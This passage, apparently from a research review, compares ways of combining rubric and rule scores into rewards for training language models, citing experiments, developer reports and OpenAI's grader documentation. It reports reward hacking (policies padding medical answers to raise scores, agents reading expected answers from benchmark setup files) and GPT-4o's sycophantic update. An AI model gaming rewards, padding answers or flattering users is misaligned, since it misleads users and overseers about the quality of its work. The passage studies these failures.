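| Scorer and rule | Kendall's correlation | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
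| Small per-constraint model, average | 0.612 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| QwQ-32B, all-or-nothing | 0.732 | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| QwQ-32B, average over constraints | 0.748 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| Bradley–Terry model, one score | 0.488 | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |

The small model agreed with people less than QwQ-32B's all-or-nothing verdicts did, yet training with it produced a better policy on two of the three benchmarks. This result alone is weak evidence about the combining rule, because the scorer changed as well. The two QwQ-32B rows are a cleaner comparison because they use the same judge. There, averaging beat all-or-nothing by 2.6 points on IFEval, 1.0 on CFBench and 5.3 on FollowBench.

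*Beyond the Trade-off* reports a correlation of 0.732 for QwQ-32B as an all-or-nothing judge. This figure is hard to interpret. The earlier table lists it under per-constraint grading, but here it belongs to verdicts on the whole instruction. Each group contains five responses, which meet one, two, three, four and five constraints. A perfect all-or-nothing judge would give 1 to the response that meets all five and 0 to the rest, so it would order four of the ten pairs and leave six tied. Its correlation would be 0.40, or 0.63 with the usual correction for ties. A judge that also wrongly passed the response that meets four would reach 0.77 with the same correction. So either QwQ-32B was too lenient or this test used finer scores than training did.

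Ren and colleagues attribute the advantage of averaging to denser rewards. They sampled five responses per prompt. If each response has a 5% chance of meeting every constraint, 77% of the groups contain no full pass, and GRPO learns nothing from them under the strict rule because all five rewards are equal. If the chance is 50%, only about 6% of groups have equal rewards. Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on just over half of the *AdvancedIF* prompts before training, so a strict reward may have given it enough to learn from. This is a guess, because the training prompts were different from the benchmark's.

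The number of constraints doesn't explain the conflict, because it would lead us to expect the opposite results. The training instructions of Ren and colleagues have one to five constraints, about three on average. A fifth of them have only one, so an average and an all-or-nothing rule give the same score for any yes/no verdict. Longer checklists like those in *AdvancedIF* ought to make full passes rarer and hurt the all-or-nothing rule more.

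The match between reward and benchmark doesn't explain the difference either. All three benchmarks in the table count only full compliance, and the average still did better. *ScopeIF* found the same for two Qwen3 policies. Averaging therefore has the better record for policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, while the evidence for all-or-nothing scoring comes from one comparison with a much stronger policy. None of these comparisons includes error ranges.

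### One rating for the whole checklist

The judge can also combine the criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues compared two rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B: their weighted sum of separate verdicts (explicit aggregation) and a single rating from a judge that reads the whole rubric (implicit aggregation). They ran the comparison in both medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The single rating gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that rated responses without a rubric, it raised the policy's score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench (medical conversations with physician-written criteria) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions). The explicit sum also beat both the untrained model and Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to control but brittle.

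The comparison changes the judge's scale as well as the formula, since one judge gives yes/no verdicts and the other chooses among ten levels. GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers after training, so the policies may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, and the gain on them was much smaller.

In further runs, trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, scores depended a good deal on what the judge was given to read. The trained model scored 23.9% when the judge had no rubric, 31.7% when the judge compared each response with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge gave a single rating based on a generated rubric. Human-written rubrics did no better than generated ones, at 34.8%.

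Importance labels such as Essential and Optional mattered less. In another set of runs, removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while training on the Essential criteria alone lowered it to 34.9%. These small differences between single runs are weak evidence, but they give no sign that marking a criterion as essential makes the policy respect it. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

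### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether compensation does harm in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts whose checklists have 20 to 30 items, using eight responses per prompt, 300 steps and three runs per method. They then gave each policy two HealthBench scores. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or lost in a long text.

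Under the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage, the number published work usually reports, would have seen an improvement.

The researchers illustrate this with the message "My baby has a fever". The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. The ProRubric policy replied with 5,300 characters and met both criteria.

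The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the reward. Lengths are averages in thousands of characters.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11.7 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10.4 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10.7 |
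| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10.6 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11.5 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9.6 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the 28-point loss. Using one rating for the whole list recovered 38%, as did ProRubric, which uses rewritten groups and failure clauses. In medicine, then, the rewriting had no measurable benefit over a single rating. Results for the larger Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern. It scored 29.5 when trained with the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the single rating, all below the untrained model's 62.5.

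Each of these policies answered less appropriately than the model it started from. ProRubric slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps and finished at 35.3. ProRubric still adds up credit across groups, so padding still raises the score.

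The untrained model scores well on appropriateness partly because its answers are short and cautious, but those answers fail most of the detailed criteria, so its behavior is not a good target for training.

### Other explanations for the fall

The earlier test on edited answers had already suggested that the formula caused the fall, because deleting the key recommendation lowered the weighted-sum score by only 0.9 points. The researchers then checked for other possible causes.

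Answers had become four times as long, but their length seems to have had little effect on appropriateness. Halving the response limit under the weighted sum shortened answers by 42% but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. When both policies were limited to 2,048 tokens, a judge that saw no rubric chose ProRubric's answer over the weighted sum's in 83% of the medical pairs where it picked a winner.

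Reweighting the criteria didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, dropped duplicates and formatting items, and gave needless tests a negative weight. Appropriateness was 25.3 after these changes. In a list of 30 items, a criterion with triple weight makes up only about a tenth of the total weight.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. The researchers conclude that the penalty works by stopping the learning. The penalty worked better with ProRubric. At a moderate setting, the policy trained with ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum with the same penalty. At the strongest setting, ProRubric led by 4.3 points, slightly short of the 5-point lead the researchers had set in advance as their test.

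The training data did not cause the drop in appropriateness. A model trained to imitate published responses for the same collection of rubrics scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model, and its coverage was about as high as ProRubric's. Each of those responses was the best of six samples by rubric score. Choosing responses by rubric score therefore does less damage than training a policy to optimise that score. Imitation did, however, lower accuracy by 5.7 points on a medical exam and by 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond.

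The fall also appeared with a different judge, though its size changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not clinicians, scored these answers. On HealthBench's own test of judges, its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On criteria about complex responses, its agreement was only 0.45, compared with 0.57, which is a concern because these answers run to 10,000 characters.

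| Appropriateness according to | No training | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | One rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 |

The weighted sum did worst under all three judges, and the other rules recovered part of the loss. Which of the other rules did best depends on the judge. Doubao-lite, which showed the smallest fall, belongs to the same family as the judge that supplied the training rewards, so it may share the weaknesses that the policy learned to exploit.

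Two judge models that compared whole answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum policy in medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. The judges disagreed on whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%.

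### Is the formula the cause?

The researchers attribute the fall to the formula, but two of their own results suggest it may not be the only cause. In one run, they kept the weighted sum and added a single criterion to every checklist, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did with grouping, and coverage didn't fall. The same addition gave 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with the single rating.

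So a good part of the damage came from something the checklists left out. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), whom *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* credits with first describing the reversal, had blamed incomplete rubrics. The two explanations are compatible, since a weighted sum rewards padding only when no criterion penalizes it. The added criterion covers nearly what the physicians' criteria measure, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method. Their formula also gave it a large weight, between a sixth and a third of the total.

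The judge also gives one verdict per group, both for the verbatim groups and for ProRubric's descriptions. A judge that reads eight items together may overlook one or disregard its failure, as judges did with the paragraph format in Asgari and colleagues' experiments. The runs therefore compare ways of asking the judge as well as ways of combining answers, and they don't measure what a strict product of the original verdicts would have done.

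The run with partial credit, which scored each group from 0 to 3 instead of yes or no, reached 36.3. This matches the strict version within the variation between runs, so the researchers do not claim that requiring everything in a group is better than giving partial credit. None of the successful rules gives a small criterion a separate reward.

### Domains where the sum did less harm

The researchers repeated the training for science questions, general dialogue and writing. Here DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored responses to 200 prompts per domain on four general criteria, such as whether the response puts the main request first and avoids repetition. The table shows the change in score from the untrained model.

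| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Scores fell in every category except writing. In dialogue, most of the drop came from the criterion about repetition, and judges working without a rubric preferred the trained policy. Whether the drop in dialogue counts as harm depends on how much a user minds a longer answer.

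The science results are harder to classify. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shown no rubric, preferred the weighted-sum policy to the untrained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed completeness and focus differently. Grouping the science criteria verbatim recovered only 2.6 points in one run, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric over three runs. Science rubrics have about seven demanding items each, such as deriving a particular quantity, and the researchers suspect that a judge performs poorly when it assesses several of these at once.

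Edits to the untrained model's answers explain part of the pattern. Adding a mention of a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and lowered it by 0.8 in science. These mentions raised the reward most where appropriateness fell furthest. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in every domain, by between 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine.

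If that explanation is right, writing should have declined as well. Unrequested material earned 18.9 points there and hurt scores on the repetition criterion more than in any other domain. The researchers wondered whether writing policies blend the extra material into the text while other policies append it, but the reward was about the same for both, and they leave the question open.

Changing the combination rule did little harm outside these tests. The 4-billion-parameter ProRubric policies averaged 46.9 over seven general benchmarks and the weighted-sum policies averaged 45.6, a difference of 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4). The weighted-sum policies did better on ResearchQA, where broad coverage of a research question raises the score, with 62.9 against 61.1 for ProRubric.

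### Remedies for particular faults

A gate can keep optional extras from making up for a missing essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them, and otherwise it is the weighted sum.

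A gate makes any wrong verdict on an essential criterion have a large effect on the score, so the team also tried to make the verdicts more accurate. Where an exact check is possible, a language model only copies the relevant value from the response, without seeing the correct answer, and code compares that value with the correct one. For the Lisbon budget, the model would copy the total and code would compare it with 300. A judge evaluates the remaining criteria.

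On three sets of training data, the method raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2, compared with rewards based only on the final answer. These gains are for the rubrics, checks and gate together, so they don't show what the gate contributes. The team also used the same 15 benchmarks to choose which version of each policy to report, though it did so for both methods.

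Another part of the package spreads out scores that are too close together to rank responses. For example, when all the responses in a group score above 0.9 on a text-matching criterion, the method stretches their scores to run from 0.5 to 1 before adding them up. If all of them fail, it stretches the scores to run from 0 to 0.5, so that no failing response gets full credit.

The gate uses the stretched scores, so this stretching can change which responses pass. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and a response scores 0.95 on each of two essential criteria, while the others in its group score between 0.96 and 0.99. Both of its scores become 0.5 and count as partial successes, so its reward is zero. If every response fails an essential criterion by a different margin, the score closest to passing rises to 0.5, and that response can pass the gate. Exact yes/no checks, such as the activity count,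 keep their values, so the gate works as expected for them.

Criteria can also depend on each other. In the Lisbon case, a plan that gives no prices can't show that it stays under 300 euros, yet a lenient judge might mark the budget as met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of error by recording which criteria are prerequisites for others and withholding credit when a prerequisite fails. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that someone has to annotate these relations, whereas ProRubric needs only the plain checklist.

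A policy may also keep missing a criterion because it never tries a response that meets it, so there is no success to reward under any formula. RuscaRL, a method by Zhou and colleagues (2025), helps the policy find such responses by showing it parts of the rubric during training, but it keeps the weighted sum and so still rewards padding. In the medical comparison, it ended at 26.7 on appropriateness and 32.1 on coverage, almost the same as the ordinary weighted sum.

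### When partial credit helps

Averaging did well in the experiments on explicit constraints and badly in the medical ones, partly because of the length of the lists. With 30 equally weighted criteria, leaving out the urgent referral lowers the score by 3.3 points, and meeting two more easy criteria raises it by 6.7. With the five Lisbon requirements, breaking the budget lowers the score by 20 points, and a policy that already meets the other four can raise its score only by keeping to the budget.

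An average therefore teaches a policy to break a constraint only when doing so makes other criteria easier to meet, which is fairly common. Suppose the user had also asked for at most 100 words. Within the limit, the policy includes practical details for every activity 30% of the time and uses a friendly tone 60% of the time. When it ignores the limit, it always does both. It meets an average of 1.9 of the three criteria when it respects the limit and 2.0 when it doesn't, so an average gives the longer plan a higher reward. An all-or-nothing reward gives the longer plan nothing, while the shorter one gets a reward 18% of the time if tone and detail are independent.

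In medicine, covering many items conflicted with stating the important one clearly, and the checklist had no item for the second aim. A gate alone would not have solved this, because a gate can only protect a criterion that is on the list.

Partial credit is most useful where full passes are rare. With all criteria in a single group, ProRubric's strict rule gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of response groups. Coverage ended 1.5 points lower than with several groups of criteria, although appropriateness didn't suffer. Partial credit for whole groups of related criteria allows more distinct scores, so it should produce fewer ties, without rewarding each small item separately.

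For a request like the Lisbon one, this favours a gate on the activity count and the budget and an average over the other criteria, provided that code can check the count and budget reliably and the policy already meets them some of the time. If the policy almost never keeps to the budget, the gate gives it too little to learn from, and an average or a graded reward for near misses is a better start. Gunjal and colleagues suggest changing the weights during training, with essential correctness first and style later, but they haven't tested this.

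## What developers report about their own reward systems

Most of the training experiments above used small policies. Developers' papers and documentation describe the reward systems they use to train the models they release or include in the services they sell. But developers choose what to disclose, and they rarely remove one part of a reward to measure its effect, so these reports are better evidence of which methods are in use than of how well those methods work.

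### Two early designs that scored rules separately

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent with 23 general rules, such as not offering financial advice. One model, trained on human preferences, scores how much raters would like a response. A second model estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken each rule. Its training data came from people who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then reported whether they had succeeded.

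In training, the main part of the reward is the preference score plus the average of 23 rule scores. The two have different ranges, so the team first subtracts each one's running mean and divides by its running standard deviation. A response that certainly violates one rule lowers the average by only about 0.04. But if the average has a standard deviation of 0.02, that drop is about two standard deviations, enough to cancel a large lead in preference score. The penalty for a violation therefore depends on how much rule scores usually vary, and it should rise as violations become rarer.

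Sparrow can also generate several responses and pick the best one. For this, Glaese and colleagues multiply the two parts instead of adding them:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \sigma\big(r_{\text{pref}} - \bar{r}_{\text{pref}}\big)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here r_pref is the preference score, r̄_pref its average on a validation set, and q_i the probability that the response follows rule i. In a plain product of probabilities, one low value can sharply reduce the score, but the root weakens this effect. A response with average preference that is certain to follow all 23 rules scores 0.50. Another response is one point above average on preference but has only a 10% chance of following one of the rules, and is certain to follow the rest. Its preference factor is 0.73 and its rule factor is 0.1^(1/23), or 0.90, so it scores higher, at 0.66. Without the root, it would score 0.07. With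 the root, it would score below the first response only if the model estimated its chance of following that rule at less than about 0.02%.

Training Sparrow on preference alone made raters like its responses more but also increased rule violations. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and in the final tests people trying to provoke one succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow did not improve on five rules, including those on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this is partly because many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rules and may have chosen responses that broke them.

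OpenAI's later design adds rule verdicts to a preference score with fitted weights. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break a policy on unsafe requests into yes/no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each is true, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{pref}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

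Most of the features φ_i are these probabilities. The others are probabilities that the response belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". The team calculates these class probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling, so the sum can also reward a combination, such as a refusal that apologises and avoids judging the user.

Mu and colleagues fit the weights to about 6,700 prompts, each with four synthetic responses whose correct order follows from the rules. For each pair in which a should rank above b, the loss is

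$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

The loss reaches zero only when the better response leads by at least one point in total score, preference score included. If the preference model puts a judgmental refusal one point ahead of a polite one, the rules have to favour the polite one by two points. Fitting the weights this way limits how much a high preference score can make up for a broken rule, because the penalties are set against the advantages the preference model actually gives to bad responses. The guarantee covers only responses like those in the fitting data. With fixed weights, the rule score is bounded but the preference score is not, so a policy could still find responses whose preference score outweighs a violation.

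In blind human evaluation, a policy trained with these rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and avoided needless refusals in 97.0%. A policy trained on human safety preferences scored 100% and 84.7%, respectively. In an earlier run on the human data, the model refused every safe request in the team's test set. The annotators worked from written guidelines, but their comparisons contained too few badly rated refusals of safe requests, so the reward model did not learn to penalise them. As with counts, a learned score can reflect a requirement only if the training pairs differ on it.

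Neither design handles requirements that a user invents for a single request. Their rules are fixed in advance, and none of the rules described here involves adding up prices or counting to a requested number.

### Rewards in recent open-weight models

Reports on newer models do cover users' stated constraints. The table shows who or what grades each kind of task in three of these reports: two on models from the Chinese company Z.ai, *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), and one on a model from StepFun, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

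| Report | What the reward covers | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-4.5* | Stated constraints | Code, a trained reward model and a critique model |
| *GLM-4.5* | Single function calls | Code, all-or-nothing |
| *GLM-4.5* | General quality | A preference-trained model and a model grading with rubrics |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Instruction following, logic, programming | Code |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Science and mathematics | A model that verifies answers |
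| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Tasks without a checkable answer | A model that compares the response with a fixed reference |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Research reports | A judge marking rubric items as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied |
| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | Format and style | Code and models |
| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | Compliance with the prompt, fluency | A reward model that reads the answer text |

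*GLM-4.5* describes its constraint training in the most detail. The team sorted constraints into 7 major and 151 minor types, including content and formatting, and assembled difficult instructions for each type. Three graders score the responses during GRPO training, but the paper doesn't specify which grader handles which types or how the three scores are combined.

The published description doesn't give the formula for combining the three scores, so it leaves unclear whether high scores from the two models can make up for a failed count. They can if the reward is an average, much as the judge's scores can in RLCF, but not if a response must pass the code's check to earn any reward.

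The team calls the mix of graders crucial and reports that it reduced reward hacking. As evidence, the team gives a training run on instruction following alone, in which the score on SysBench, which tests whether models follow system prompts, rose with the reward for about 1,000 steps. The curve is encouraging, but the section has no comparison between the full system and versions that leave out one of the three graders. General-quality training also covers instruction following, because annotators weigh it with safety and factual correctness when they choose the better response.

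For function calls, where the model asks a program to do something, *GLM-4.5* does publish a formula. The reward is 1 if the call has the right format and matches an annotated correct call in every field, and 0 otherwise. A restaurant booking with the right date and time but a table for four instead of five scores 0. Requiring an exact match is practical here because each step has one annotated answer to compare with, whereas the Lisbon request has many correct answers. Even for function calls, an exact match would reject a free-text field that has the right meaning but different wording.

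The GLM team found that penalising problems such as mixed languages, repetition and formatting mistakes during general training is inefficient, because they often appear in less than 1% of outputs. At a rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups of 16 responses would contain the fault, and a penalty would have no effect in the other groups. The team therefore collected prompts likely to trigger the faults and trained on those. The same approach should work for a constraint that a policy breaks only occasionally.

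*Step 3.5 Flash* reports an ablation on an internal model in which, after 450 training steps, using a model to verify science and mathematics answers gave results 2.0% better on average than using a standard answer-checking program. One likely reason is that the program rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. For tasks without a checkable answer, StepFun builds its length penalty into the confidence of the model that compares responses, so the policy gains less from winning with a longer response.

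*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* warns that a coarse or incomplete reward encourages the policy to take shortcuts. It recommends unit tests (small tests with known right answers) for the reward code, based on the kinds of output the policy actually produces in each domain. For the Lisbon checker, these tests would include plans with nested bullets and prices per person.

Rising rewards and benchmark scores don't rule out hacking, and an audit in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, suggests how much hacking might inflate a score. The developers' largest model passed the checking program in 500 of 712 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol read the full record of each passing attempt and flagged 24 (4.8%) as exploits. In eight of them, the agent had read the expected answer in the task's own setup files. Counting the 24 as failures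 lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. The flagged passes came from 10 tasks, and the audit flagged none in the other 79. The audit covered a benchmark rather than a training reward, but training on checks with the same weaknesses would reinforce those exploits.

### A service that lets customers write the formula

OpenAI has let customers train its models with their own rewards through a service called reinforcement fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Graders*, a grader returns a number, usually from 0 to 1, and can be a string comparison, a text-similarity measure, a language model or a Python program. A "multigrader" combines the scores from several graders with a formula that the customer writes, using arithmetic and functions such as minimum, maximum and logarithm.

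In the page's own example, the model has to extract a name and an email address, and the formula lets a correct name partly compensate for a wrong address. A similarity measure grades the name, so small misspellings lower the score only slightly, while the address must match exactly. The formula is `(name + email) / 2`. OpenAI says that the address has to be right, and that wrong addresses score between 0 and 0.5. A response with a perfect name and a wrong address gets half the full reward. Using `email * (1 + name) / 2` instead would give every wrong address zero and leave the scores of correct ones unchanged.

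For the Lisbon request, a customer could gate the score on the count and the budget with `count * budget * (free + tone + details) / 3`.

Python graders run without network access, so they can't look up real prices, though the customer can supply a price list with the training data. If the grader crashes, the grade is 0. A plan whose layout crashes the parser would then get the same grade as a plan that exceeds the budget, and the policy would learn to avoid that layout.

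OpenAI advises customers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because gradual changes help the training algorithm identify which improvements matter. Its guidance page includes no experiment to support this design tip, and the comparisons of strict and partial rewards described earlier have conflicting results. OpenAI also warns that policies can exploit a model grader, and suggests detecting this by looking for high grader scores alongside poor ratings from human experts.

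OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its list of retirement dates, *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access to new jobs on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. Remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may end sooner, because OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini on 23 October 2026, and a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that it was the only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft has also offered reinforcement fine-tuning with multigraders on its Azure cloud, for o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5.

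These pages document what customers can build, but not which formulas OpenAI uses for its own models. The developers of most leading closed models have not published their reward designs.

### One reward signal weakening another

OpenAI gave an unusually specific account of a closed model's rewards after a failed April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company found that the update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, days after releasing it.

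OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that training combines several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights affect how the trained model behaves. The update it discusses added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

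A weighted sum can produce this effect without any change to the primary signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user feedback. If feedback has a weight of 0.3, flattery lowers the total by 0.05. At a weight of 0.5, it raises the total by 0.05, and training reinforces it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither its weights nor its formula. The company described its assessment as early, and the update also changed the handling of memory and recent data, so the feedback signal may not be the whole cause.

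OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

The episode did not involve countable constraints, and the account contains no evidence that the model became worse at counts or budgets. But the same arithmetic would apply to them. An added signal for how much users like a plan could outweigh the penalty for overspending, even if the budget check still worked perfectly.
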